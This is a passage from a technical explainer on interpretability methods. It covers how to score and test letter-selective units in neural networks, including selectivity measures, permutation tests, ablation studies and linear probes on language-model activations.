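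fc6.1199 clearly carries information about butterflies, but even a higher threshold doesn't make it a good detector of them. If only the 60 pictures that activate it most count as alarms, one alarm is false, but the unit misses 1,182 of the 1,241 butterflies. Recall was also low across the network when Gale and colleagues allowed 5 percent false alarms.

Gale and colleagues concede that whether to call such a unit a "detector" is "a terminological point". One could reserve the word for units with perfect recall and specificity, or apply it to any unit for which some threshold produces more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The invented K unit meets the second standard because, at a threshold of 0.5, it has nine hits, one miss and two false alarms. Gale and colleagues allow that someone might defend a lower standard, but they think the word implies more than 8 percent recall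 at perfect precision.

Cut-offs also vary between papers. Martin points out that the Bristol group called units "localist", meaning dedicated to one thing, at a minimal difference of 0.5 in one paper, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. The choice of criterion can also change the result. In his networks for classifying iris flowers, 97 percent of units had a precision above 0.75, but only 2 percent had a minimal difference above 0.5. It is safer to report the score, the threshold and the number of inputs in each class, and let readers decide what to call the unit.

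### Network Dissection

Units in image networks often respond to part of a picture, so a score can also depend on where the feature is. *Network Dissection* (2017) does this with images in which annotators have marked the location of each concept. For unit $k$, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all image locations. It then compares the locations above that level, $M_k$, with the locations marked for concept $c$, $L_c$:

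$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For the letter K, $L_c$ would be the part of each image that the K occupies. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that even the best examples reach only about 0.30. Scores are low partly because the unit's active region is always 0.5 percent of all locations. If buses covered 5 percent of locations, a unit that was active only on buses could score at most 0.1. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up to the original Network Dissection paper, defends the threshold because other values change the number of detectors but leave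 the ranking of networks the same. That is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it does not show that any particular unit detects buses.

Gale and colleagues tested that separately. They showed 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from three bus classes, to 49 units in three networks that the method had labeled as bus detectors. All the units were more active for buses on average, but no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most. The unit with the highest IoU in one of the networks had none. The test is somewhat harsh because each photograph has only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background counts as an error, but this is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

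### Rare letters

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested measures for a more basic failure. They corrupted the labels of units whose correct labels were known and checked whether the score fell. One test deleted half of the positive labels at random, and the other added random false ones until the number of positives doubled. A measure passed if the score dropped noticeably for more than 90 percent of units in both tests.

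Of 18 measures, five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the area under the precision–recall curve, and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ROC area, computed as above, fell for only 53 percent of real units when half the labels disappeared. The difference between the two class means, a close relative of CCMAS, fell for 60 percent. Precision among the most active inputs never fell when false labels were added. (The paper treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, the reverse of the usual direction, so it calls this last measure "recall".)

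These failures matter for letters because testing a slightly wrong description is like using spoiled labels. Suppose that 200 words in a list of 10,000 contain a K, and 100 of those begin with one. A unit that responds to K anywhere in a word, and to nothing else, has a ROC area of 0.995 for "begins with K", because the other 100 K words are only about 1% of the 9,900 words that don't begin with K. Conversely, a unit that responds only to an initial K has a perfect top-60 precision for "contains K". In both cases, F1 is 0.67 for the wrong description and 1 for the right one.

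Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare concepts. The invented unit shows the effect if the ten K words stay the same and the other words become 100 times as numerous, with 8,800 at 0 and 200 at 0.95.

| Measure | 90 other words | 9,000 other words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal difference | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0 | 0 |
| CCMAS | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.98 | 0.98 |
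| ROC area | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Precision among the top ten | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with the K label | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The first five scores are the same for both lists, even though 200 of the 210 words that activate the unit in the longer list have no K. Martin dropped ROC area after finding it unreliable when classes differ in size, and recommends maximum informedness. Judging from the table, though, informedness seems to have much the same weakness.

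ROC area is insensitive to the base rate, so it can be used to compare a K unit fairly with an E unit, although E is far more common. An F1 of 0.09 reflects the word list as much as the unit, and would rise if the classes were balanced. It therefore makes sense to report ROC area with precision and recall at a stated threshold, along with the proportion of K words. For choosing the best description of a unit from many candidates using a single measure, correlation has the best record. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones on units whose function was already known. Correlation averaged 0.88 out of 1, ROC area 0.76, and precision among the top inputs 0.67.

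### Searching many units

All of this assumes that the experimenter chose the unit and the letter in advance, but experimenters usually look for the best match. The word network of Bowers and colleagues has 200 hidden units and 30 letters, which makes 6,000 pairs. If no unit responded to any letter, a test at the 5 percent level would flag about 300 pairs by chance.

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of locations tested, the standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, after all its weights were replaced with random numbers. The researchers tested whether directions in each layer correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Some correlations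 were significant at the 5 percent level, although the network had learned nothing.

The best chance score can look impressive when the word list is short. With 100 words, ten of them containing any given letter, the highest ROC area among 6,000 unrelated pairs would be roughly 0.85. With all 1,000 words of the network's vocabulary it would be about 0.61. (Both figures treat the pairs as independent, which is only approximately true.)

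A permutation test measures what chance can do with the actual data. The experimenter leaves the activations alone, deals the words' spellings out among them at random, and computes the score again. After $B$ such shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T_b$ is the score on shuffle $b$. Adding 1 to both parts keeps the p-value from ever being zero, and the smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$.

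This formula applies to one pair. For 6,000 pairs, the simplest correction is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent level by 6,000, but then each pair needs at least 119,999 shuffles before it can pass. Including the search in the test takes fewer shuffles, and 999 are enough. On every shuffle, the experimenter scores all 6,000 pairs and keeps only the highest score. A pair counts as a discovery if its score on the unshuffled data beats 95 percent of these maxima. Moving whole spellings, instead of shuffling each letter separately, preserves the correlations between letters.

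The invented unit would easily pass the shuffle test. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten K labels to 100 words, and only 66 of them give a ROC area of 0.98 or more. Passing shows only that the link between unit and label is unlikely to be due to chance. Unit fc6.1199 would almost certainly pass too. So would a unit that responds to long words, when the letter being tested is E, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to spelling. Shuffling only among words of the same length fixes the problem with length. The experimenter would have to score the same architecture with random weights to find out whether training produced the selectivity.

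The other correction is to search in one half of the data and test in the other. The highest score in a large search is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new words. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applied this idea, with an uneven split, to units in an image network. The researchers used 80 percent of their images to check candidate labels, and confirmed a label if at least 80 percent of its images activated the unit. For one unit, "crosswalk" passed with 89 percent. This criterion is weak because it does not limit how many other images also activate the unit. The researchers then ran Mann–Whitney tests on the remaining 20 percent to see whether each unit was more active for its own label than for the others.

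For letters, the two halves should share no words, and the experimenter should fix the unit, the letter and the threshold before looking at the second half. Only the unit-letter pairs that passed on the first half then need testing, so the correction for multiple tests is much smaller. The experimenter should report the score from the second half. Splitting the list leaves fewer words for each score. If the list has only ten K words, each half gets five, and a single word changes recall by 20 percentage points.

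## Letter-selective units in word networks and the effect of removing them

To find out whether a network uses a letter-selective unit, researchers remove the unit and see which inputs the network then gets wrong. Papers that borrow from neuroscience call this a lesion, and most machine-learning papers call it an ablation. Bowers and colleagues measured the selectivity of every letter-selective unit in their word network and the effect of removing it, and the two measurements were almost unrelated.

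### Training conditions that produce letter units

The word network is a version of Botvinick and Plaut's 2006 model of human short-term memory. Its hidden layer has feedback connections, which let it hold a list in memory. Bowers and colleagues trained it under four conditions, combining two tasks (repeating single words or recalling lists of up to nine words in order) with two vocabulary sizes (30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words).

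The researchers stopped the list training once the network could recall lists of six familiar words half the time, about as often as people do. This took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one. The single-word networks were perfect on familiar words within 30,000 trials, but the researchers continued training them to a million. They then scored the hidden units of each network.

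| Training | Recall of novel words | Units with a letter selectivity above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81 percent | none |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100 percent | none |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | very poor | none |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 33 |

Bowers and colleagues count 23 of the 30 letters as having at least one selective unit, although their table of the 33 units contains only 22 different letters. Fourteen letters have a unit that reaches 0.5, the level they use for strong selectivity.

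Networks that start from different random weights can end up with different hidden units, so the researchers repeated all four conditions five times. Letter units again appeared only after list training on the large vocabulary. Runs in that condition averaged 23.8 selective codes at the 0.1 criterion (standard deviation 3.35) and 12.4 at 0.5 (standard deviation 2.61). If the averages count units, as the wording suggests, the network with 33 had unusually many.

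### The superposition catastrophe

Bowers and colleagues explain the result by what list recall demands of the hidden layer. It has to hold several words at once, so their activation patterns pile up on the same units. Suppose four units encode four letters with these overlapping patterns:

$$K=(1,1,0,0),\quad M=(0,0,1,1),\quad D=(1,0,1,0),\quad F=(0,1,0,1)$$

Each of these patterns identifies its letter on its own. But K and M together give (1,1,1,1), as do D and F, so the sum does not distinguish the two pairs. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem, known as the superposition catastrophe, in 1986. The problem disappears if each letter has its own unit, because K and M then activate two units and D and F activate the other two.

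A network can also resolve an ambiguous blend by producing whichever sequence its training made most likely, as Botvinick and Plaut had argued their model did. This is feasible with 30 words, which can form about 430 million six-word lists. It is harder with 300 words, which can form about 690 trillion, because far more lists are compatible with any given blend. The strategy also fails on new words, because a word that never occurred in training is never the most likely answer. This would explain why the network trained on lists of the 30 words did so badly on new words, while the network trained on the same words one at a time got most of them right.

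The explanation is incomplete because letter units can be at most part of the network's code for a list. The lists "kit, ban" and "kin, bat" contain the same letters, so a hidden layer containing only letter units, one per letter, could not tell them apart. Some other part of the layer must encode which letters belong together and in what order.

Bowers and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that letter units emerge whenever a task is hard and training is long. They made single-word recall harder by shrinking the hidden layer from 200 units to 100, 50, 25 and 10. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, not far short of the 15 million for lists, but none of these networks had a unit above 0.5.

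They also rebuilt three earlier models of list recall. Two could recall novel syllables and had 18 and 12 units above 0.5. The third failed on novel letters and had none, but it also received each letter as a pattern over five input units instead of one, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), a network held several words at once without having to remember their order, and the number of selective codes grew with the amount of superposition.

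Two later studies from Bristol suggest that superposition doesn't fully explain selective units. Martin varied the pressure from superposition in his own recurrent networks and found that increasing it did not produce more highly selective units. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) found selective units in networks that process one input at a time and have no feedback, so superposition could not have caused them. The inputs were strings of 500 zeros and ones, divided into ten classes, and all the strings in a class shared a block of ones. The standard network had an average of 18 units that separated one class from all the others by a margin of at least 0.05. These units disappeared when the researchers randomly switched off about 40 percent of the shared block.

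In their other experiments, selective units became much more common, averaging 74 per network, when training used 90 percent dropout, which disables a random 90 percent of the hidden units at each step. Selective units became rare when the output layer had one unit per class. The word network's output layer has one unit per letter, which may be why its hidden layer had no letter units after single-word training. Superposition remains a plausible reason for the difference between single words and lists, but networks can develop selective units without it.

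### Removing one unit at a time

Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 selective units in turn and tested the network on all 1,000 words, one at a time. Twenty-nine of the units were more active for their letter than for anything else. After losing any one of these, the network still recalled at least 99 percent of the words without that unit's letter. It failed on an average of 25 percent of the words that contained the letter, though the figure ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the unit.

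| Unit | Letter | Selectivity | Failures on words with the letter | Other units more active for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | I | 0.99 | 0% | 152 |
| 152 | I | 0.42 | 100% | 155 |
| 56 | X | 0.86 | 0% | none |
| 175 | N | 0.80 | 0% | none |
| 200 | V | 0.75 | 0% | 35 |
| 18 | K | 0.73 | 33% | none |
| 183 | F | 0.36 | 81% | none |
| 174 | Y | 0.18 | 69% | none |

Unit 155 is the most selective unit in the network, but removing it had no effect on words with an I. Removing unit 152, which has less than half the selectivity score of unit 155, made the network get all of those words wrong.

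Of the 29 units, 14 score 0.5 or higher. Removing one of these caused failures 16 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for the other 15. The correlation between score and failure rate is about −0.23, which could easily be chance with so few units, so it doesn't show that selective units matter less. But the scores don't help predict which removals do damage.

Part of the reason is that selectivity concerns only a unit's activation, while the effect of a removal also depends on the unit's outgoing connections. The total input to the output unit for the letter I is

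$$z_I = b_I + \sum_j v_{Ij}\,h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, $v_{Ij}$ is the weight of its connection to the output unit, and $b_I$ is a constant. Removing unit $j$ changes the sum by $-v_{Ij}h_j$. If $v_{Ij}$ is close to zero, the unit can separate I words perfectly and still contribute nothing to the output. A larger change may also be harmless if the right letter had a comfortable lead over its competitors. (The unit affects the rest of the hidden layer too, through the feedback connections, so this sum is only the direct part of its influence.)

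### Does redundancy explain the harmless removals?

Eight of the 29 removals caused no failures. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a second unit for the same letter may sometimes take over, as unit 152 might when unit 155 is removed. Such a unit exists in four of the eight cases.

For the letter I, though, any backup works in only one direction, since unit 155 did not make up for the loss of unit 152. Suppose the output unit for I needs a total input of 1 to win, unit 152 supplies 1.2 and unit 155 supplies 0.3. The network still works without unit 155 because unit 155 was never important. If both units supplied 1.2, the network would work without either one, which is what redundancy normally means. Removing one unit can't show whether that unit is a true backup or one the network barely uses.

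The letter V would be a better test. Units 35 and 200 both respond to it, and removing either one alone did no harm. If the network failed on V words with both units removed, the units would be backups for each other. If it still got those words right, it would have to be relying on something else. Bowers and colleagues report removing units only one at a time, so this remains open.

Redundancy of this kind cannot explain the other four cases. J, N, X and Z each have a single selective unit, and the network still recalled every word containing the letter after losing that unit. Unit 56 separates X words from all others by at least 0.86, so a researcher with only the recording would probably call it the network's X detector. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the network must also have a code for X distributed over units that are not individually selective.

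The letters with no selective unit support this conclusion. B, C, G, H, L, P, S and T are missing from the table, yet the network without its K unit still recalled 99 percent of the words that have no K, most of which contain at least one of these eight letters. The network evidently doesn't need a dedicated unit to reproduce a letter.

Bowers and colleagues point out that even advocates of grandmother cells expect a brain to have many copies of each cell, so that losing one would make little difference. By that standard, an average failure rate of 25 percent from removing 1 unit in 200 is surprisingly high. But this argument makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because damage counts as evidence that the selective unit matters, and there may be another copy whenever a removal does no damage. Removing all the selective units for a letter together would avoid this problem. It would also help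 to remove some unselective units for comparison. The published table includes no such removals, so it doesn't show whether K words depend more on unit 18 than on an ordinary unit.

### Units that switch off for a letter

The remaining four units are less active for words with their letter than for any other word, so their selectivity scores are negative. Removing unit 122 or unit 92 caused more damage than removing any other unit in the table. Without unit 122, which switches off for O, the network failed on all 900 words that have no O and recalled every word that has one. Without unit 92, which switches off for V, it failed on 97 percent of the words that have no V. Removing the other two, for I and U, affected only 4 and 6 percent of the words without their letter.

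Bowers and colleagues interpret these as "anything-but" units, part of a distributed code for all the other letters, and prefer not to count them as letter units. But the result may have a simpler cause. Removing a unit fixes its activation at zero, and a low activation in unit 122 normally means that the word contains an O, so removing the unit may have the same effect as adding an O to every word. The failure rates fit both explanations, but the network's specific mistakes would help to distinguish them. If the network recalled "kit" as "kot" and "ban" as "bon", the missing unit was acting as a signal for O. If the wrong vowels varied, the "anything-but" interpretation would be more likely.

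The same issue affects any experiment that sets units to zero, because zero is not always a neutral value. A common alternative is to set each unit to its average activation over many inputs.

### Letter position in networks that read images

In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words* (2021), Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues trained image networks as models of the visual word form area, a region of the human brain that responds more to written words than to other images. The networks first learned to recognize pictures of objects and scenes, then 1,000 written words that varied in position, size, font and case. A small set of reading-selective units emerged, according to *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary from CEA, the research institute behind the study. Some units were tuned to a letter at a particular place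 in the word, counted from the beginning or the end, and others to pairs of letters.

To investigate how such units arise, Agrawal and Dehaene then compared literate networks, which had learned words, with illiterate ones, which were trained only on pictures. They called a unit word-selective if its response to words exceeded its response to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. The last hidden layer had about four such units in the illiterate networks and between 40 and 100 in the literate ones.

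To find out what these units encode, Agrawal and Dehaene fitted a regression to each unit's activation $a$ for 1,000 words:

$$a \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{26}\sum_{p=1}^{8} b_{\ell p}\,x_{\ell p}$$

Here $x_{\ell p}$ is 1 if letter $\ell$ is in position $p$ and 0 otherwise, so each word becomes a list of 208 zeros and ones. A unit that responds to K anywhere gets a similar weight $b$ for K at all eight positions, while one that responds only to K at the start of a word gets a single large weight. Counting positions from both ends of the word gave the best fit, so that WORD has W and O in positions 1 and 2, and R and D in positions 7 and 8. A few units responded to one letter regardless of position, but most were selective for one or several letters at a specific position.

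They used the grid of strings described earlier to follow this position code through the network. In the first layer, every word-selective unit responded to its letters at a fixed place in the image. In the last hidden layer, only 3.4 percent did, while 83.1 percent responded to their letters at a fixed place in the word.

The layers between them contain units that respond to a letter next to a space, like the J unit that responded after any space. Agrawal and Dehaene call these "space bigrams" because they detect a pair of characters, one of which is a space. Later units combine their outputs. For example, one unit that responds to G at the start of a word receives input from units that detect a G anywhere within a limited area, and from others that detect any round letter, such as G or O, to the right of a space. Units with other preferences inhibit it, which narrows its response to G.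 Units that respond to letters in the middle of a word are selective for that position partly because the space bigrams at the edges inhibit them.

A test that shows letters at only one position can easily mislabel a space bigram. Suppose an image has eight letter positions, and a unit responds to a K in the third position if the second is blank. In the following strings, a dot marks a blank.

| Image | Why the unit does or doesn't respond | Response |
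|---|---|---|
| ··kit··· | K in third position, blank before it | yes |
| kit····· | K in first position | no |
| ·skin··· | K in third position, but S before it | no |
| s·k·i··· | K in third position, blank before it | yes |

If every word in the experiment starts at the third position and every K word begins with K, the unit perfectly separates words that contain K from words that don't. Its ROC area is 1, and the experimenter reports a K detector. If the same words all start at the first position, the unit never responds and its ROC area is 0.5, so the experimenter discards it. With the full grid, the unit responds to 1 of the 20 K images and has an ROC area of 0.525.

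As with the J unit, only the spaced string in the last row shows that the unit needs a blank rather than the start of a word. This distinction matters less in the later layers, because units there kept their preference for a position in the word even when the letters were spaced apart.

The same danger exists in recordings from human brains. In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026) recorded over 1,000 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who read and listened to sentences. A test using only words that begin with W would have missed one neuron, which responded to words with a W in the middle or at the end, such as "flowers", but not at the beginning, such as "will".

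Another neuron responded to K, but also to V, Y and Z, which all contain a V shape in some orientation. It preferred K and V at the start of a word and Y and Z in the middle. If an experimenter had compared K only with letters like O and S, this neuron would have looked like a K detector. These are individual examples, and the journal's editors judged the evidence for the study's main claims incomplete, partly because it does not establish how many neurons behave this way.

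### Removing many reading units together

Hannagan and colleagues also removed the reading-selective units from their networks, which caused a deficit specific to reading. Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, did something similar on a much larger scale with Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it written words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and ranked units by how much more strongly and reliably they responded to the written words. They then set the top-ranked units to zero, a few more at a time, until the model's accuracy at distinguishing real words from invented ones fell below 65 percent. To reach that point, they had to zero 6.89 percent of the units in the layers they had chosen.

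Reading accuracy on words held out from this search fell by 32 percent relative to the intact model. Performance on a set of visual puzzles did not change significantly, and performance on matching sentences to pictures improved by 10 percent. Removing the same number of units at random from the same layers reduced performance by 21 percent on both reading and the puzzles, and by 13 percent on sentence matching.

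The random removals are the most informative part of this experiment. The researchers kept removing word-selective units until reading failed, so the failure itself shows little. Removing random units also did about two-thirds as much damage to reading. The word-selective units differ in that the model's other abilities survived without them, but this evidence is limited because there were only 12 puzzles. Some of the reading errors were also blank or garbled answers, which may reflect a general breakdown in the model's output more than a failure to recognize the word.

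The effect also depended on the layer. Removing word-selective units from the vision layers or the language model's attention layers reduced performance on the puzzles more than on reading. A unit's stronger response to words therefore did not guarantee that removing it would affect reading in particular. These units respond to words in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model of this size has units for single letters.

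### The dispute over class-selective units

Most research on whether selective units matter has used networks that classify photographs, where a class such as "monarch butterfly" corresponds to a letter. Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units did no more harm than removing others, and that networks which generalize well depend less on individual units. They suggested that this is partly because the units in such networks are less selective. If so, a researcher who studies only the highly selective units may be studying units that the network does not need.

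*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found severe damage to a small number of classes. The two results are compatible, because overall accuracy is an average. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the test images and its accuracy changes by $\Delta A_c$, overall accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \sum_c \pi_c\,\Delta A_c$$

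In a network with 1,000 equally sized classes, removing a unit could reduce accuracy on one class from 80 percent to zero but lower overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the unit was unimportant. The effect is easier to see in the word network, which has far fewer letters than the 1,000 classes in this example. Removing unit 152 causes errors on 100 of the 1,000 words, and removing unit 18 causes errors on 33. If a letter is rare in ordinary text, even a total loss of accuracy on words containing it could barely change the average. The experimenter should therefore report the loss of accuracy separately for words with and without the letter.

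The choice of selectivity score also weakens Morcos and colleagues' conclusion that selectivity does not predict importance. A unit's CCMAS can be high for several classes at once, so it would not be surprising if the score failed to predict importance. The word network provides stronger evidence because its selectivity scores require complete separation and still fail to predict the damage from removing a unit.

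A unit can also matter for a class other than the one it seems to detect. Martin removed units from his own networks and measured the effect on each class. A unit's importance for a class was weakly associated with its selectivity for that class, but the class that suffered most was rarely the one for which the unit was most selective. If this holds for letters, a unit labeled "K" from recordings could matter more for another letter. In the word network, though, when units that switch on for a letter were removed, almost all the damage was to words with that letter.

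Removal experiments test only trained networks, which have already adapted to the units they have. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units at all by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity. Penalizing it raised the accuracy of one image network, ResNet18 trained on the Tiny ImageNet photographs, by over 2 percent. In a smaller network, ResNet20 trained on the CIFAR-10 images, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks can evidently recognize a class about as well when no single unit represents it, and an experimenter who scores units one at a time would find nothing in such a network.

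## Training a linear probe across many units

Two units together can encode a letter exactly even if neither isolates it. Let $k$ be 1 if a word contains a K and 0 otherwise, let $m$ do the same for M, and suppose that two hidden units have the activations

$$h_1 = k + m, \qquad h_2 = m.$$

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
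| milk | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 has the same activation for "kit" as for "mat", so no threshold on it separates the K words from the others. Its ROC area on these four words is 0.875, and unit 2's is 0.5, which is chance. But a linear probe with weights 1 and −1 separates them without error, because its output, shown in the last column, is 1 for the K words and 0 for the rest. An experimenter who scored the units one at a time would have rated unit 1 a mediocre K detector and discarded unit 2.

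### Recording the activations

To train a probe, the experimenter runs the words through the frozen network and saves one activation vector per word. In the word network of Bowers and colleagues, that vector is the 200 hidden activations. A language model has more vectors to choose from. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Each layer includes a block of hidden units called the MLP, and a probe can read either these units or the residual stream.

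The choice between probing MLP units and probing the residual stream matters if the experimenter cares about individual units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neuron" for the MLP units. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of these separately, which makes a single unit more likely to be meaningful on its own. Nothing comparable favors the individual axes of the residual stream. A probe that can weight every axis can find a direction in either the MLP units or the residual stream.

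A word may also span several tokens. These models read from left to right, so the activations at a word's first token contain no information about its later tokens beyond what can be predicted from the text so far. Acharya and colleagues tried both the activations at the word's last token and the average over all its tokens. For a word's last letter, the last token worked better, at 31 points above the nuisance floor compared with 18 for the average. For the first letter, the average worked better, at 51 points compared with 43. An experimenter who uses activations from the end of the prompt instead also measures the effect of whatever the prompt asked.

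Code can easily record the wrong token. Software that processes prompts of different lengths together pads the shorter ones with blank tokens, before the text for some models and after it for others. An early version of Acharya and colleagues' code assumed that the padding came after the text, which was wrong for Gemma-2. They noticed because Gemma-2-9B seemed to name a word's first letter correctly only 9.8 percent of the time, but was always right when it generated text normally. Printing the token beside each saved vector would catch this error sooner.

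### Fitting the weights

Units differ in their typical activations, so the experimenter first standardizes each one:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \bar h_j}{s_j}$$

The mean $\bar h_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ come from the training words only. The probe then turns a weighted sum into a probability that the word contains a K:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j z_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

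This is logistic regression. Training chooses the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ to minimize

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if word $i$ contains a K and 0 if it does not. The first part is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability. A word costs 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The second part, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights.

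The penalty is necessary because a layer often has more units than the experimenter has words. With 4,000 units and 1,000 words, some set of weights will fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. The two-unit example also needs a penalty, because its weights already separate the words without error. Doubling them would push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and lower the first part of the loss, so without a penalty the weights would keep growing. Acharya and colleagues set the penalty strength $\lambda$ to 0.001. If the result is sensitive to $\lambda$, the experimenter should choose it using validation words that are in neither the training set nor the test set.

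### One letter or twenty-six

A word can contain several letters, so identifying which ones it contains requires 26 separate probes, each trained to distinguish words that contain one particular letter from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues used a separate probe for every category, including mutually exclusive ones such as the language of a text.

A word has only one first letter, so a single 26-way probe is also possible. It has a weight vector for every letter and turns the 26 sums $s_\ell$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

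$$p(\ell) = \frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{s_{\ell'}}}$$

Acharya and colleagues use this version. It always gives exactly one answer, whereas separate probes may predict both K and C for the same word, or none of the 26 letters. Its weights are harder to interpret because only the differences between the letters' weights affect the prediction. For example, a unit may have a positive weight for K but a larger one for C, so a higher activation counts against K when C is the main alternative.

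A probe's overall accuracy can also hide failure on a rare letter, and the rarest letters may not be tested at all. Acharya and colleagues exclude any class with fewer than five examples, so some of their letter tasks have fewer than 26 possible answers.

### Choosing a layer and a threshold

Experimenters usually train a new probe at each layer and want to report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, that score is partly due to luck. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three groups and probed 12 layers. For each test group, they chose the layer that did best on the other two. Choosing the layer with the highest test score instead would have raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points on any task. They acknowledge that their choice of layer still depends partly on the test group, because the probes they used to choose it were trained partly on that group's words. Experimenters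 can avoid this by choosing the layer with validation words, which are used for neither training nor testing.

The sample of words may matter more than the layer. When Acharya and colleagues redrew the sample three times for five of their models, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points. A layer that scores one point higher than its neighbor may therefore not be better. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and splits, and reporting every layer's score as well as the peak.

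For a rare letter, the result also depends on how confident the probe must be before it counts as saying "K". Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test words contain a K, and consider the same invented probe at two thresholds:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | Always "no K" |
|---|---|---|---|
| K words found | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0 |

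The lenient version has lower accuracy than a rule that never finds a K, but higher F1. F1 depends heavily on the threshold, while the probe's ROC area is the same in both columns. As with single units, the experimenter should report ROC area alongside F1, precision and recall, with those three measured at a threshold fixed on the validation words.

A common adjustment for rare classes, which Gurnee and colleagues use, is to give more weight to the loss on each K word so that the two classes count equally in training. This stops the probe from ignoring the rare class, but it also makes the probe estimate probabilities as if half of all words contained a K. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe will tend to behave like the lenient version.

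Precision and recall can also suggest what the probe or unit is detecting. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that was active for every passive verb but also for neighboring prepositions and some other participles, which gave it high recall but low precision. A unit that detects K anywhere in a word would also have high recall and low precision if the experimenter had labeled only words that begin with K as positive. Another of Gurnee and colleagues' units had an F1 score above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations in the raw counts. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were underrepresented in the comparison set.

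### A weight is not a response

In the two-unit example, the probe gives unit 2 a weight of −1, the same size as unit 1's weight, even though unit 2's average activation is the same with or without a K. The weight is large because subtracting unit 2 cancels the part of unit 1's activation that comes from M, so it doesn't mean that unit 2 switches off for K. Standardizing the units changes the weights to about 0.71 and −0.5, which are just as misleading.

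Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of M. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights might cut in the wrong place. In a second example, a channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. Including it helps because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Using both raises the correlation with the true label from 0.83 to 0.92.

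They also show how to convert the weights of a linear probe into responses. If $s = \sum_j w_j h_j$ is the probe's weighted sum, the response of unit $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_j, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

In the example, $s$ equals $k$. If the four words are equally common, the formula gives 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, so unit 1's activation rises by 1 when a K is present and unit 2's doesn't change.

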